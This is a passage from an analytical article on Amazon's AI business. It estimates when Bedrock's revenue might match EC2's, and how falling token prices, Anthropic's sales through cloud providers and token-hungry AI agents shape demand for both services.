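The 59% fall in spending per token is only an illustration, because the 17-fold increase in tokens covers every customer and the 7-fold increase in spending covers only some of them. If all customers together spent ten times as much as a year earlier, which fits SemiAnalysis's estimates, the fall would be 41%. Spending per token can also drop without any price cut, for example if customers switch to a cheaper model or attach long documents to their questions, which adds many low-priced input tokens. Amazon's revenue per token would fall by the same percentage as customers' spending per token only if Amazon's share of each sale stayed the same.

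Prices of individual models can fall faster, as the 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna showed. If revenue per token had fallen that much across all of Bedrock, a 17-fold rise in tokens would have increased revenue only 3.4-fold. Revenue per token could fall faster than it has so far if most customers decided that a cheap model was good enough, rather than spending their savings on better models, which usually cost more per token.

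### When Bedrock would catch up

Suppose EC2 has annual revenue of E and grows at a rate of e a year, while Bedrock has revenue of B and grows at b. After t years, EC2's revenue is E × (1 + e)^t and Bedrock's is B × (1 + b)^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

**years to parity = ln(E/B) / ln((1 + b)/(1 + e))**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far behind Bedrock is. The bottom measures how much it catches up each year.

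If EC2 has $80 billion in annual revenue and Bedrock has $10 billion, EC2 is eight times as large. If EC2 grows 30% a year and Bedrock doubles every year, Bedrock catches up in 4.8 years. After four years, Bedrock would have $160 billion and EC2 $228 billion. A year later, Bedrock would be ahead, with $320 billion to EC2's $297 billion. If Bedrock grew 60% a year instead, it would take ten years to catch up.

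This table shows the number of years for other growth rates, with the same starting sizes:

| EC2's yearly growth | Bedrock grows 40% | Bedrock grows 60% | Bedrock doubles | Bedrock triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 28.1 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 40% | Never | 15.6 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Growth of 30% is a reasonable middle case for EC2. This is slightly above the 27% estimated earlier for core because EC2 also rents out AI machines, and demand for those has been rising faster.

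When Bedrock would catch up with EC2 depends much more on Bedrock's growth rate than on the uncertainty about the two services' current sizes. If EC2 grows 30% a year and Bedrock doubles each year, starting Bedrock at $13 billion would bring parity after 4.2 years instead of 4.8. If EC2 were twice as large as assumed, parity would come only 1.6 years later. Reducing Bedrock's annual growth from 100% to 60% would add more than five years.

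A constant growth rate is also the least realistic part of the calculation, because businesses usually grow more slowly as they get larger. Suppose that EC2 grows 30% a year, while Bedrock triples in the first year, doubles in the second, grows 60% and 40% in the next two, and then grows at the same rate as EC2. After four years, Bedrock would have gone from $10 billion to $134 billion and EC2 would have reached $228 billion. Bedrock would then stay at 59% of EC2's size. To reach parity, it would have to keep growing faster than EC2 long after its first burst of growth.

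Because prices are falling, Bedrock's use would have to grow much faster than its revenue. If revenue per token falls 59% a year, Bedrock has to handle nearly five times as many tokens each year to double its revenue. By the time it reached parity with EC2 after 4.8 years, it would be handling about 2,000 times today's volume. If revenue per token falls 40% a year, it would still be handling more than 300 times today's volume.

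Bedrock would catch up with EC2 sooner if Jassy meant profit when he said "as big a business". Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was about 55% in the first quarter of 2026. AWS as a whole had a margin of 39% in the third quarter. If EC2's margin is the same as AWS's and both margins hold, Bedrock would match EC2's profit once its revenue reached about 70% of EC2's. In the case where Bedrock doubles every year, that would take four years. Such a high margin is plausible partly because AWS seems to count only its own share of Claude sales as revenue, which lowers both the revenue and the costs it reports.

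### Whether AWS could reach $1 trillion

Jassy's forecasts for AWS as a whole limit how large its parts can become, and he has raised them quickly. For several years he had thought AWS might have annual revenue of about $300 billion in ten years' time. In March 2026 he told employees that AI gave it a chance of reaching "at least double that", according to Reuters' *Amazon CEO sees AI doubling prior AWS sales projections to $600 billion*. In July he told analysts that AWS would "very possibly" reach $1 trillion eventually, according to Fortune. By October he had given a timeframe of five to ten years. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported for the Associated Press that Jassy believes this will happen. Bishop (2026), in *Andy Jassy’s prediction*, used the more careful "could" and noted that no business has ever had that much revenue.

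Jassy's forecast more than tripled in about seven months, while AWS's run rate rose by 22% between the first and third quarters. Most of the change therefore came from his higher expectations for AI, and he could lower the forecast just as fast after a disappointing year. But his record on AI revenue is good. In October 2023, he predicted that generative AI would bring AWS tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, according to Fortune. AWS's AI run rate passed $25 billion less than three years later.

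From a run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or 18% a year to reach it in ten. If it grows 40% in each of the next two years, as Jassy expects, its run rate would be about $361 billion. It would then have to grow 40% a year for three more years to meet the five-year deadline, or about 14% a year for eight more years to meet the ten-year one. The ten-year version is much easier to believe, because the five-year version requires AWS to keep growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years even when it is several times its present size.

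A $1 trillion AWS could have room for parity. Suppose that EC2 and Bedrock each had revenue of $320 billion, which would leave $360 billion for everything else. From the starting sizes used above, they would need these yearly growth rates:

| AWS reaches $1 trillion in | AWS as a whole | EC2 | Bedrock | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 40% | 32% | 100% | 31% |
| Ten years | 18% | 15% | 41% | 14% |

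In the ten-year case, Bedrock would need to grow only slightly faster than AWS is growing now, but for a decade. EC2's growth would also have to fall to about half the 30% assumed earlier for the two services to fit within the $1 trillion Jassy forecasts for all of AWS. If EC2 kept growing at 30% and Bedrock grew at 60%, they would each reach about $1.1 trillion after ten years, and together they would be more than twice his forecast.

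Jassy gave a reason on the October call to expect that EC2 won't slow down much. He said that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems in companies' own buildings and data centers, and that this share will move to the cloud over 10 to 20 years. If the cloud's share rose from 15% to 85% while total IT spending and AWS's share of the cloud market stayed the same, AWS's revenue would grow 5.7-fold, to just over $1 trillion. That is 19% a year over ten years or 9% over twenty, not counting any new spending on AI.

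That result is probably too high. Jassy also promises companies lower operating costs when they move, so each dollar they now spend on their own systems should become less than a dollar of revenue for cloud providers. Some systems may never move, and Microsoft and Google will compete for those that do. But even half the increase would give EC2 years of growth that has little to do with AI. A company that moves its payroll system to AWS needs computers to run it from the first day but adds to Bedrock's revenue only if it later builds AI into the system.

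## Whether customers will use several models and buy them through Amazon

Jassy expects most customers to use several AI models and to buy them through Bedrock for its security, its controls and the freedom to switch. Either prediction could come true without the other. An online shoe shop could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google every day but buy them directly from each company, adding nothing to Bedrock's sales. A bank could use only Claude and buy all of it through Bedrock because its security department has already approved AWS.

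### Six to eight good models

Jassy said on the October call that six to eight models could be capable of handling at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, according to Millward. He expects them to differ in speed, cost and how well they reason, write code and handle images. In July he expected "at least a half dozen" comparable models within the next few years, according to StatementDog's transcript.

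The 95% figure is awkward for his argument. If each of these models can do 95% of a company's work, the company can use just one for nearly everything. It might still want a second to get a lower price or to do the remaining 5%, but having many good models to choose from isn't by itself a reason to use several.

The remaining 5% could account for much of the spending. Suppose a company has 95 ordinary jobs that each use $1 worth of tokens and five hard jobs that each use $20 worth. The hard jobs would cost $100 in total and the ordinary ones $95. Whichever lab has the best model for hard problems would then get more than half of the company's spending, even if the company spread its ordinary work over six models.

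Jassy cites TensorFlow, a library of ready-made code for building and training AI models. Google released it in 2015, and people expected it to dominate. PyTorch, which Facebook released about a year later, is now much bigger. Jassy concludes that early leaders never end up as the only thing people use.

The example shows that an early lead can disappear, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has necessarily won already. But it is weak evidence that customers will use several models side by side, because many programmers moved from one framework to the other. If companies treat models the same way, most will use one main model at a time and occasionally replace it. Both frameworks are also free, so nobody built a large business by selling access to them together. AWS made its money from the machines that ran them, which is EC2's business rather than Bedrock's.

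"Never" is also too strong. AWS was the early leader in cloud computing and, by Jassy's own account, still leads.

In April, according to MarketBeat, Jassy had used databases and analytics as examples instead. These fit better because large companies often run several databases for different jobs, though they don't necessarily buy them all in one place. Scott Morrell, who runs the cloud services firm Centroid Systems, told CRN that about 40% of its new work combines Oracle's cloud with another, such as AWS or Microsoft's. Centroid is a longtime Oracle partner, so its customers aren't typical, but they show that companies will connect two suppliers' clouds when they want something from each.

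### What Anthropic's customers do

Anthropic's IPO prospectus is good evidence of how companies buy models, because Anthropic sells both directly and through the big clouds. The prospectus and press reports about an earlier confidential version also contain some information about its largest customers.

Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. The prospectus doesn't name them. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats some investors' guess that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let users choose among models from several labs. If the guess is right, companies that already use several models provided almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. They are unusual customers, though, because they sell that choice to programmers. An insurer that wants to process claims has less reason to give its staff a choice of models.

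Most of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own obligations to pay for computing. So far, customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026 because its models had fallen behind in practical quality. He mentions people's dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable's data retention issues and how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had risen 144% the quarter before, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

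The slowdown in Anthropic's growth fits Jassy's view that the labs will keep overtaking one another. It is weaker evidence that individual companies use several models, because growth would also slow if new customers chose OpenAI and stayed there. Some people attribute the slowdown to a seasonal dip instead.

Other evidence suggests that customers may prefer products built on a single lab's models. In July, Jassy named Claude Code and ChatGPT as runaway successes among AI applications. Anthropic built Claude Code around its own models, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT. Jassy expects existing business software to become the largest source of demand eventually, but most of it doesn't yet use AI heavily. His prediction that customers will use several models is therefore mostly about customers who haven't chosen yet.

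### How routing saves money

Companies have a practical reason to use several models if they can send easy work to a cheap one and hard work to an expensive one, as AWS's smart routing does. A simpler router can follow fixed rules, such as sending every question about a parcel to the cheap model. It can also try the cheap model first and send the question to the expensive one if the answer looks doubtful.

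The shoe shop pays $218.70 a month if Claude Sonnet 5 answers all 60,000 questions and $52.92 if Ergo does, with caching in both cases. Suppose a router sends Ergo nine questions out of ten. Nine tenths of the Ergo bill plus one tenth of the Claude bill would be $69.50. The real total is higher, because each model needs its own saved copy of the returns policy. If AWS has to save each copy 100 times a day, the monthly bill is:

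| | Ergo (54,000 questions) | Claude Sonnet 5 (6,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $21.60 | $7.20 |
| Policy, saved to the cache | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| Policy, reused | $3.06 | $1.80 |
| Output | $16.20 | $9.00 |
| **Total** | **$48.36** | **$40.50** |

The shop pays $88.86 and saves about $130, or 59% of the all-Claude bill, before any fee for the router. But if each wrong answer costs the shop $1 in staff time, 130 extra mistakes a month, or one in every 415 questions that Ergo answers, would cancel the saving. Routing makes more sense for long and expensive jobs, where it saves dollars per job rather than a fraction of a cent.

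The shop could also do its routing outside Amazon, either by writing its own rules or by using an independent service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many sellers. An independent router could send Ergo requests to a seller that charges less than Bedrock. AWS keeps more of each dollar when a customer uses Ergo than when it uses Claude, so a cautious customer might want to check how often Amazon's router picks Amazon's model.

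### What makes switching hard

On Bedrock, switching models can be as simple as changing the model name in the request, but getting the same quality of work from the new model takes longer.

The shop's *prompt*, the standing instructions sent with every question, has probably grown over months of trial and error. Someone noticed that the model promised refunds too easily and added a sentence to stop it. Someone else added an example of a polite refusal. A different model may not need those corrections, or may follow them so strictly that it refuses refunds that customers are owed.

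The shop then has to test the new model. It might give the model 500 old questions and compare its replies with approved answers, which a person could do in a few days. Testing is harder when the model also takes actions. If it can issue refunds, the shop has to check whether it issues the right ones, in the right order, and what it does when the payment system fails halfway through.

Tools cause another problem. To look up an order, a model has to write its request in an exact format, with the order number in the right place, so that the shop's software can act on it. Labs use different formats. Bedrock has a common format that works with many of its models, which saves the shop from rewriting that part of its software, but it doesn't help with the prompt or the testing, which are usually most of the work.

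Switching may become harder as models keep more of a customer's information between requests. Most models so far have been *stateless*, so the customer sends everything the model needs each time. Jassy said in April that the future lies in *stateful* services, which store the conversation, the actions taken so far and the user's identity. Bedrock Managed Agents, which Amazon developed with OpenAI, is one of these. A company that keeps months of history in a service designed for OpenAI's models can't move to Claude just by changing the model name in its requests. The product could therefore weaken one of the main reasons Jassy gives for using Bedrock.

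A company that uses Bedrock to avoid lock-in with OpenAI or Anthropic may end up locked in with AWS, because its permissions, spending limits, content filters and logs would all be there. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) treats the prospectus as a lesson in the risks of relying on one vendor, and those risks apply to a cloud provider as much as to a lab. But many companies already depend on AWS for nearly everything else and may not mind depending on it for models too.

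### OpenAI's arrival and Bedrock's catalog

For most of Bedrock's existence, customers couldn't get OpenAI's best models there because Microsoft had exclusive rights to offer them through its cloud. After that exclusivity ended, AWS added GPT-5.4 to Bedrock on 28 April 2026. The next day, Jassy called the arrival of OpenAI's models "a big deal" and said people had wanted them in Bedrock for a long time.

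By the end of October, Bedrock's catalog included three GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Sol, and two OpenAI models for cybersecurity. It also included four new Claude models and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not Gemini, which Google sells through its own cloud. Jassy told investors in July that all of the leading, comparable models would be in Bedrock. For that to happen, Google would have to supply Gemini to a competitor. A company that wants Gemini alongside Claude and GPT currently has a reason to buy from Google instead.

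Amazon also intends to build its own frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Jassy said in July that AWS could have "a wildly successful business without its own Frontier model", but that building one would let Amazon control its costs and lower prices for customers, train the model on the tasks that matter most to them, and set its own pace. When an analyst asked in April how focused he was on Nova, Amazon's existing family of models, he didn't mention it in his answer. Ergo is a more serious attempt than Nova, though it is still well behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own test.

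A strong Amazon model would help Bedrock because Amazon would keep the whole price, and no lab could withdraw the model or offer it to direct customers first. But it would also make Amazon a more direct competitor of the labs whose models it sells. According to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its products.

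Labs sometimes offer new models on their own services before they reach Bedrock. When GPT-5.4 reached Bedrock, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which Jassy said would follow in the next couple of weeks. Features can take longer. AWS launched built-in web search for OpenAI's models sometime between the end of July and the end of October, at least three months after the first of those models reached Bedrock. OpenAI had offered web search to its direct customers since 2025. Such delays may be unacceptable to a start-up that competes on having the newest features, but they would matter little to a bank that spends six months testing a model before using it.

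### Why a company would buy from AWS

Amazon can offer some customers an arrangement they would struggle to get from a lab. On 2 December 2026 it made Claude available inside customers' own data centers, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and runs the machines. The customer's software uses Bedrock just as it would in Amazon's data centers, but the questions and answers stay on site. The arrangement is for government bodies, banks and others that can't let certain data leave their premises. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those looking into it.

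Few companies have such strict requirements. More often, companies use Bedrock because they already have a contract with AWS, keep their data there and have set up their employees' permissions. Adding a model to an existing account is easier than asking the purchasing and security departments to approve another supplier. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the clouds' sales networks as a way to reach far more customers than it thinks any single organization could easily reach directly.

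Anthropic's sales show how many customers buy this way. The 2023 to 2025 shares in the table come from 龙, the 2026 share from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and the revenue from Rijo. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sold through clouds | All other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
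| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

The clouds' share of Claude sales more than quadrupled in two years, then almost stopped rising because sales through Anthropic's other channels grew about as fast. In the first half of 2026, the clouds and the other channels each sold about three and a half times as much as in all of 2025.

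The clouds' share of Claude sales is larger if we exclude subscriptions, such as the monthly fee for the Claude app, which Bedrock doesn't compete for. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the two leading labs, made $789 million from subscriptions in 2025 and about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use. If none of the subscriptions went through the clouds, about 57% of the pay-by-use revenue, which is the part Bedrock could hope to win, was already going through a cloud provider.

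That cloud provider wasn't always Amazon. Google and Microsoft sell Claude too, so a customer who wants both Claude and GPT can get them from Microsoft as easily as from AWS. In 2023, Fortune described Amazon as ahead of Microsoft in choice of models. Amazon has since gained OpenAI's models but lost much of that lead. CRN put Google Cloud's sales growth at 103% in a headline that accompanies Millward's article, against 39% for AWS. Google Cloud is a smaller business that also sells office software, and neither figure isolates AI models. Still, the figures give little reason to think that AI customers are all choosing Amazon.

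Anthropic also has a reason to sell directly, since in 2025 cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold. It could pass part of that saving on to direct customers as a discount.

Jassy expects technically capable companies to build small models of their own from their private data, and he recommends doing so with SageMaker, an AWS service separate from Bedrock. A company that did this could use several models but make little use of Bedrock.

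### How much depends on Anthropic

The May estimate by SemiAnalysis that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models doesn't mean that Claude accounted for the same share of their spending. A customer who used Claude once and Llama all day would count. It also dates from within a month of OpenAI's arrival. But Bedrock and Anthropic have grown at similar enough rates to suggest that Claude is a large part of Bedrock's business:

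| Period | Spending on Bedrock | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026, compared with the second half of 2025 | At least 4.3 times as much | 4.8 times as much |
| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Nearly 7 times as much (Fortune 500 companies only) | At least 9.8 times as much |

The first Bedrock figure combines the quarterly increases Amazon reported. Anthropic's 9.8 is based on the assumption that the company's revenue rose in every quarter of 2025, and so was no more than $1.7 billion in the third. The Fortune 500 figure probably understates Bedrock's total growth. Even so, if many customers were moving from the labs to Bedrock, Bedrock should be growing clearly faster than the labs, and in these figures it isn't.

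OpenAI's arrival makes Bedrock less vulnerable to a bad year at Anthropic. Suppose that Claude accounts for $75 of every $100 that customers spend on Bedrock, and that a third of that spending moves to GPT. Bedrock still takes in $100 if customers switch within it, but only $75 if they go to OpenAI directly. Before April 2026, customers who wanted OpenAI's best models had to leave Bedrock. Whether they now stay is the most direct test of Jassy's argument, and Amazon could settle the question by publishing Bedrock's sales of each lab's models.

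Amazon would still gain something if customers left Bedrock to buy Claude directly from Anthropic. It is set to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, so some of the Claude usage that customers buy directly will run on Amazon's machines. Anthropic would pay AWS for that computing, but none of the customers' payments would go through Bedrock. If Amazon counts Anthropic's payments as EC2 revenue, each customer who switches would make Bedrock smaller and could make EC2 larger.

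## How AI agents raise demand for both services

Bedrock's sales could rise quickly even if AWS won no new customers, because an agent uses far more tokens on one job than a model uses to answer one question. Jassy said in April that "most of the value companies derive from AI will be through agents," according to MarketBeat. Agents also need ordinary computers, which AWS rents out through EC2.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

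Suppose a customer tells the online shoe shop that a shoe arrived with a split sole and asks for a replacement pair one size smaller. A model on its own could explain the returns policy. An agent can arrange the replacement by repeating a short loop:

1. A program called a *harness* sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, such as one that looks up orders.
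2. The model replies with a request to use a tool.
3. The harness runs the tool and gets a result, for example the date and price of the order.
4. The harness adds the request and the result to the *context*, the text the model reads each time, and sends the whole context back.
5. The loop continues until the model replies with a final answer instead of a tool request.

Most models keep nothing between requests, so the harness has to send everything again at each step. The model then processes the customer's message again, along with all the tool results so far.

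Assume the job takes 20 steps. The context starts at 2,400 tokens, the same as for one of the shop's ordinary questions. At each step the model writes 100 tokens and the tool returns 900, so the context grows by 1,000. The model reads 2,400 tokens at the first step, 3,400 at the second and 21,400 at the last. If n is the number of steps, s the starting context and g the growth per step, then

**total input = n × s + g × n × (n − 1) / 2**

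That comes to 238,000 tokens, nearly 100 times as many as for the single question. Caching doesn't change how many tokens the model has to take into account, but it makes most of them much cheaper. The table uses Claude Sonnet 5's prices and assumes AWS has cached none of the text beforehand.

| | One question | 20 steps, no caching | 20 steps, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at the normal price | 2,400 | 238,000 | – |
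| Input saved to the cache | – | – | 21,400 |
| Input reused from the cache | – | – | 216,600 |
| Output | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Cost** | **$0.009** | **$0.744** | **$0.175** |

Caching cuts the agent's bill by 76%, but the job still costs 20 times as much as the question. Doubling the job from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the input by 3.7, to 876,000 tokens, and the cost with caching by 2.7.

Programming agents use even more tokens, because they read long files and test results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models try to fix 500 real software bugs, with four runs per model on each bug. On average, a fix took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a programming puzzle that a model answers in one reply. In their detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reused input was the largest part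 of the cost at every stage, even though it was discounted.

Some of this use is waste. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same fault. The expensive runs weren't reliably more successful. With several of the costlier models, about half the times the agent opened or changed a file, it had already worked on that file. The models also tended to use more tokens on faults that none of them could fix than on faults they all could, probably because they didn't detect when to stop.

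The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their successors may waste less. Harnesses are improving too. In its October 2026 results, Amazon says its new Strands harness lowers the cost of agent tasks by 32% compared with other harnesses running the same models. If every customer got that saving, they would have to run 47% more tasks to keep Bedrock's sales level.

### What AWS sells for agents

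A programmer can write the loop in an afternoon, but making it safe for real customers takes much longer. The shop has to keep one customer's details out of another's conversation, let the agent issue refunds without giving it unlimited access to the shop's money, and be able to check afterwards what it did. According to StatementDog's transcript, Jassy said in July that the work of putting the necessary pieces together had stalled many projects before they reached real use.

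AgentCore supplies those pieces, and customers can buy them separately. The charges below come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*.

| Part of AgentCore | What it does | What AWS charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs each session separately from the others | Processor and memory time |
| Memory | Keeps conversations and facts for later use | Data or records stored and retrieved |
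| Identity | Lets the agent use other systems on a person's behalf | Nothing extra with Runtime or Gateway |
| Gateway | Connects the agent to tools | Each call, at $0.005 per thousand |
| Policy | Checks each action against the company's rules | Each check, at $0.025 per thousand |
| Observability | Records what the agent does | Data collected, stored and searched |
| Evaluations | Scores the agent's work | Each scoring job, plus tokens for AWS's scoring model |

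Strands is a free, open-source toolkit for building agents. Developers can run those agents on their own computers, on AgentCore or with another provider, so Amazon earns money from Strands only if they run their agents or models on AWS. Amazon has also previewed Strands Box, which restricts what an agent can reach wherever it runs.

Bedrock Managed Agents is for companies that want to assemble less of their agents themselves. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, it combines OpenAI's models with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and normally runs on AgentCore. AWS opened it to a limited group of customers in April 2026 and to the public by the end of October, though it is still a preview.

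The two products affect Bedrock's token sales differently. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) states that all inference for Managed Agents runs on Bedrock. An agent on AgentCore can use any model, including Google's Gemini, which Bedrock doesn't offer. A company could therefore run thousands of agents on AgentCore and buy all their tokens from Google.

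AWS can also sell Bedrock tokens to customers whose agents run elsewhere. OpenAI lets customers set up Codex on their own computers to send requests to Bedrock, and eligible customers can count that use toward their existing AWS spending commitments.

### Paying for tokens and paying for computing time

AWS's price list includes an example much like the shoe shop's agent, in which a company handles a million support requests a month. Each request takes ten minutes and involves ten calls to a model and ten to tools. The agent spends nine of those minutes waiting for a model, another system or the customer, and AWS doesn't charge for the processor during that time. Processor and memory time cost $0.0067 per request, or $6,703 a month.

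That figure excludes the cost of the model. With the same starting context and growth per step as before, ten steps would cost about 7.5 cents in tokens with Claude Sonnet 5 and caching, or $75,000 a month. With Ergo, the monthly cost would be about $19,000. Gateway would add $50, and a rule check on every tool call would add another $250. Even with Ergo, the cheaper model, the company would pay almost three times as much for tokens as for computing time, and with Claude it would pay eleven times as much.

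Agents that do heavy work on their own machines have different costs. A programming agent might copy a large collection of code, change it and run tests for hours. At first, AgentCore could run sessions of up to eight hours, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025). AWS has since added an option to run agents on EC2 machines in the customer's own account. Several agents can share a machine, and sessions can last up to 14 days. SecurityBrief New Zealand mentions software development and security reviews as likely uses.

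For this option, customers pay the ordinary EC2 price plus a management fee of 12%, or 7.8% for some machines with graphics chips. In AWS's example, a three-hour job on a machine with eight virtual processors costs $0.87 for EC2 and $0.10 for the fee. About 89% of the bill is therefore for EC2, even though the customer ordered the machine through a Bedrock-branded product.

Heavy users can save money with the EC2 option. An agent that kept eight virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory busy for an hour would cost $1.29 at the usual AgentCore rates. The EC2 machine in AWS's example has the same capacity and costs $0.32 an hour, including the fee. The usual rates can be cheaper for an agent that mostly waits, because the company doesn't have to pay for a whole machine.

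### How many agents companies use

Amazon has published several figures about agents, and all of them show fast growth:

| When | Amazon's figure |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 1 million downloads of AgentCore's developer kit |
| April 2026 | More than 25 million downloads of Strands; a new agent deployed on AgentCore as often as every 10 seconds |
| October 2026 | Tens of thousands of AgentCore customers; twice as many agents deployed in the third quarter as in the previous three combined |

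The last figure, which Millward reports, is the most impressive. If customers had deployed the same number of agents in each of the previous three quarters, they would have deployed six times that number in the third quarter of 2026. But deploying an agent only means installing it where it can run. A developer might deploy a test version and then a corrected one without ever releasing either to customers. Amazon hasn't said whether it would count those as one agent or two, or how many agents are still running a month later.

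The other figures have similar problems. One agent every 10 seconds would be 8,640 a day, but "as frequently as" suggests a peak rather than an average. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a toolkit, because automated systems often download the same software each time they test a program. AgentCore has tens of thousands of customers, but Bedrock as a whole already had more than 125,000 in April, so many Bedrock customers probably don't use AgentCore.

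All of this evidence comes from the company selling the product, and none of it is a count of agents in regular use. Futurum Research found that most large companies had yet to use inference broadly in their everyday systems, which suggests that regular use was still limited in mid-2026. That would leave room for growth, but it would also mean that many deployed agents are still trials, which companies can easily cancel.

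Bedrock's token volume is a better measure of usage, because idle agents add nothing to it. Even so, its nearly 17-fold increase over a year doesn't require agents to be common. If one in six of the shoe shop's questions became a 20-step job, the shop's token use would rise about 17-fold with no new customers. With caching throughout, its bill would rise only about ninefold, so its spending per token would fall by 47% without any change in prices.

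A 47% fall is within the 41% to 59% range estimated earlier for Bedrock. A shift toward agents could therefore explain much of the decline in spending per token, if Amazon counts reused tokens. The shift would also make the token count a poor guide to revenue, because most of the extra tokens would be the cheapest kind.

### Jassy's flywheel

Jassy argues that AI and AWS's older services increase each other's sales. On the October call he described this as a *flywheel*, a cycle in which each step strengthens the next. Companies put their applications and data in AWS and run inference close to them. They then need more computing, storage and networking for agents' tools and for training. 鲍 describes one more step, in which AWS reinvests in its basic services and so attracts more companies.

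Companies probably do tend to run inference where they keep their data, but permissions are a better reason for this than distance. The shoe shop can apply the controls it already has in AWS to an agent that runs there. Distance matters less because all the text the agent sends to the model over 20 steps comes to about a megabyte, less than many photographs, and would take little time to send to another company's data center.

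Even this doesn't guarantee sales for Bedrock. AWS's documentation lists OpenAI and Google Gemini among the model providers that AgentCore's harness can use. A company that keeps its data and tools in AWS but uses Gemini as its model takes part in most of Jassy's flywheel without buying any tokens from Bedrock.

The idea that agents need ordinary computing has stronger support. An AI chip runs the model, but a CPU handles tasks such as looking up an order, opening a web page or testing a program. Hof (2026), in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*, even calls agents the cloud's new customers. The company that owns the agent still pays, but a programming agent can start a computer, run its tests and shut the computer down without waiting for an employee.

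Agents also need somewhere to store what they find. Many use a *vector database*, which stores each passage of text as a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. The shop's agent could use one to find the rule on faulty goods even if the customer wrote only that "the bottom came off". Jassy said in July that AI was increasing demand for storage and these databases.

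Training agents also requires ordinary processors (CPUs). In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that it does more of what scored well. If a model tries 1,000 programming problems 16 times each, and each attempt takes ten minutes to test, one round uses nearly 2,700 hours of machine time, and developers run many rounds. Jassy says most of the computing for this kind of training and for agents' tools runs on CPUs rather than AI chips.

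Meta, which builds its own models, has committed to using tens of millions of Amazon's Graviton processor cores. Jassy told investors in April that these would handle the CPU-heavy work behind Meta's agents. If Meta rents the cores through EC2, its agents will add to EC2's revenue but perhaps not to Bedrock's.

It is harder to tell how much of the recent growth in AWS's core services comes from AI. The run rate for those services rose about 6% in the second quarter of 2026, which is fast for a business of that size and fits Jassy's account. But companies were also moving older systems out of their own data centers, which increases use of core services even without agents.

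### Why EC2 becomes harder to catch

If agents increase sales of both services, Bedrock's growth will also add to EC2's revenue, making it harder for Bedrock to become as large as EC2. How much harder depends on how many dollars EC2 gains for each new dollar of Bedrock revenue.

In the earlier example, EC2 starts at $80 billion and grows 30% a year, while Bedrock starts at $10 billion and doubles every year, so Bedrock catches up after 4.8 years. In the table, each dollar of Bedrock growth also adds some EC2 revenue.

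| Extra EC2 revenue per new dollar of Bedrock revenue | Years to parity |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| $0.25 | 5.5 |
| $0.50 | 6.4 |
| $1.00 | Never |

These delays are somewhat too long, because the 30% growth rate already allows for some demand from AI. The table also leaves out customers like Meta, whose agents may add to EC2's revenue without using Bedrock.

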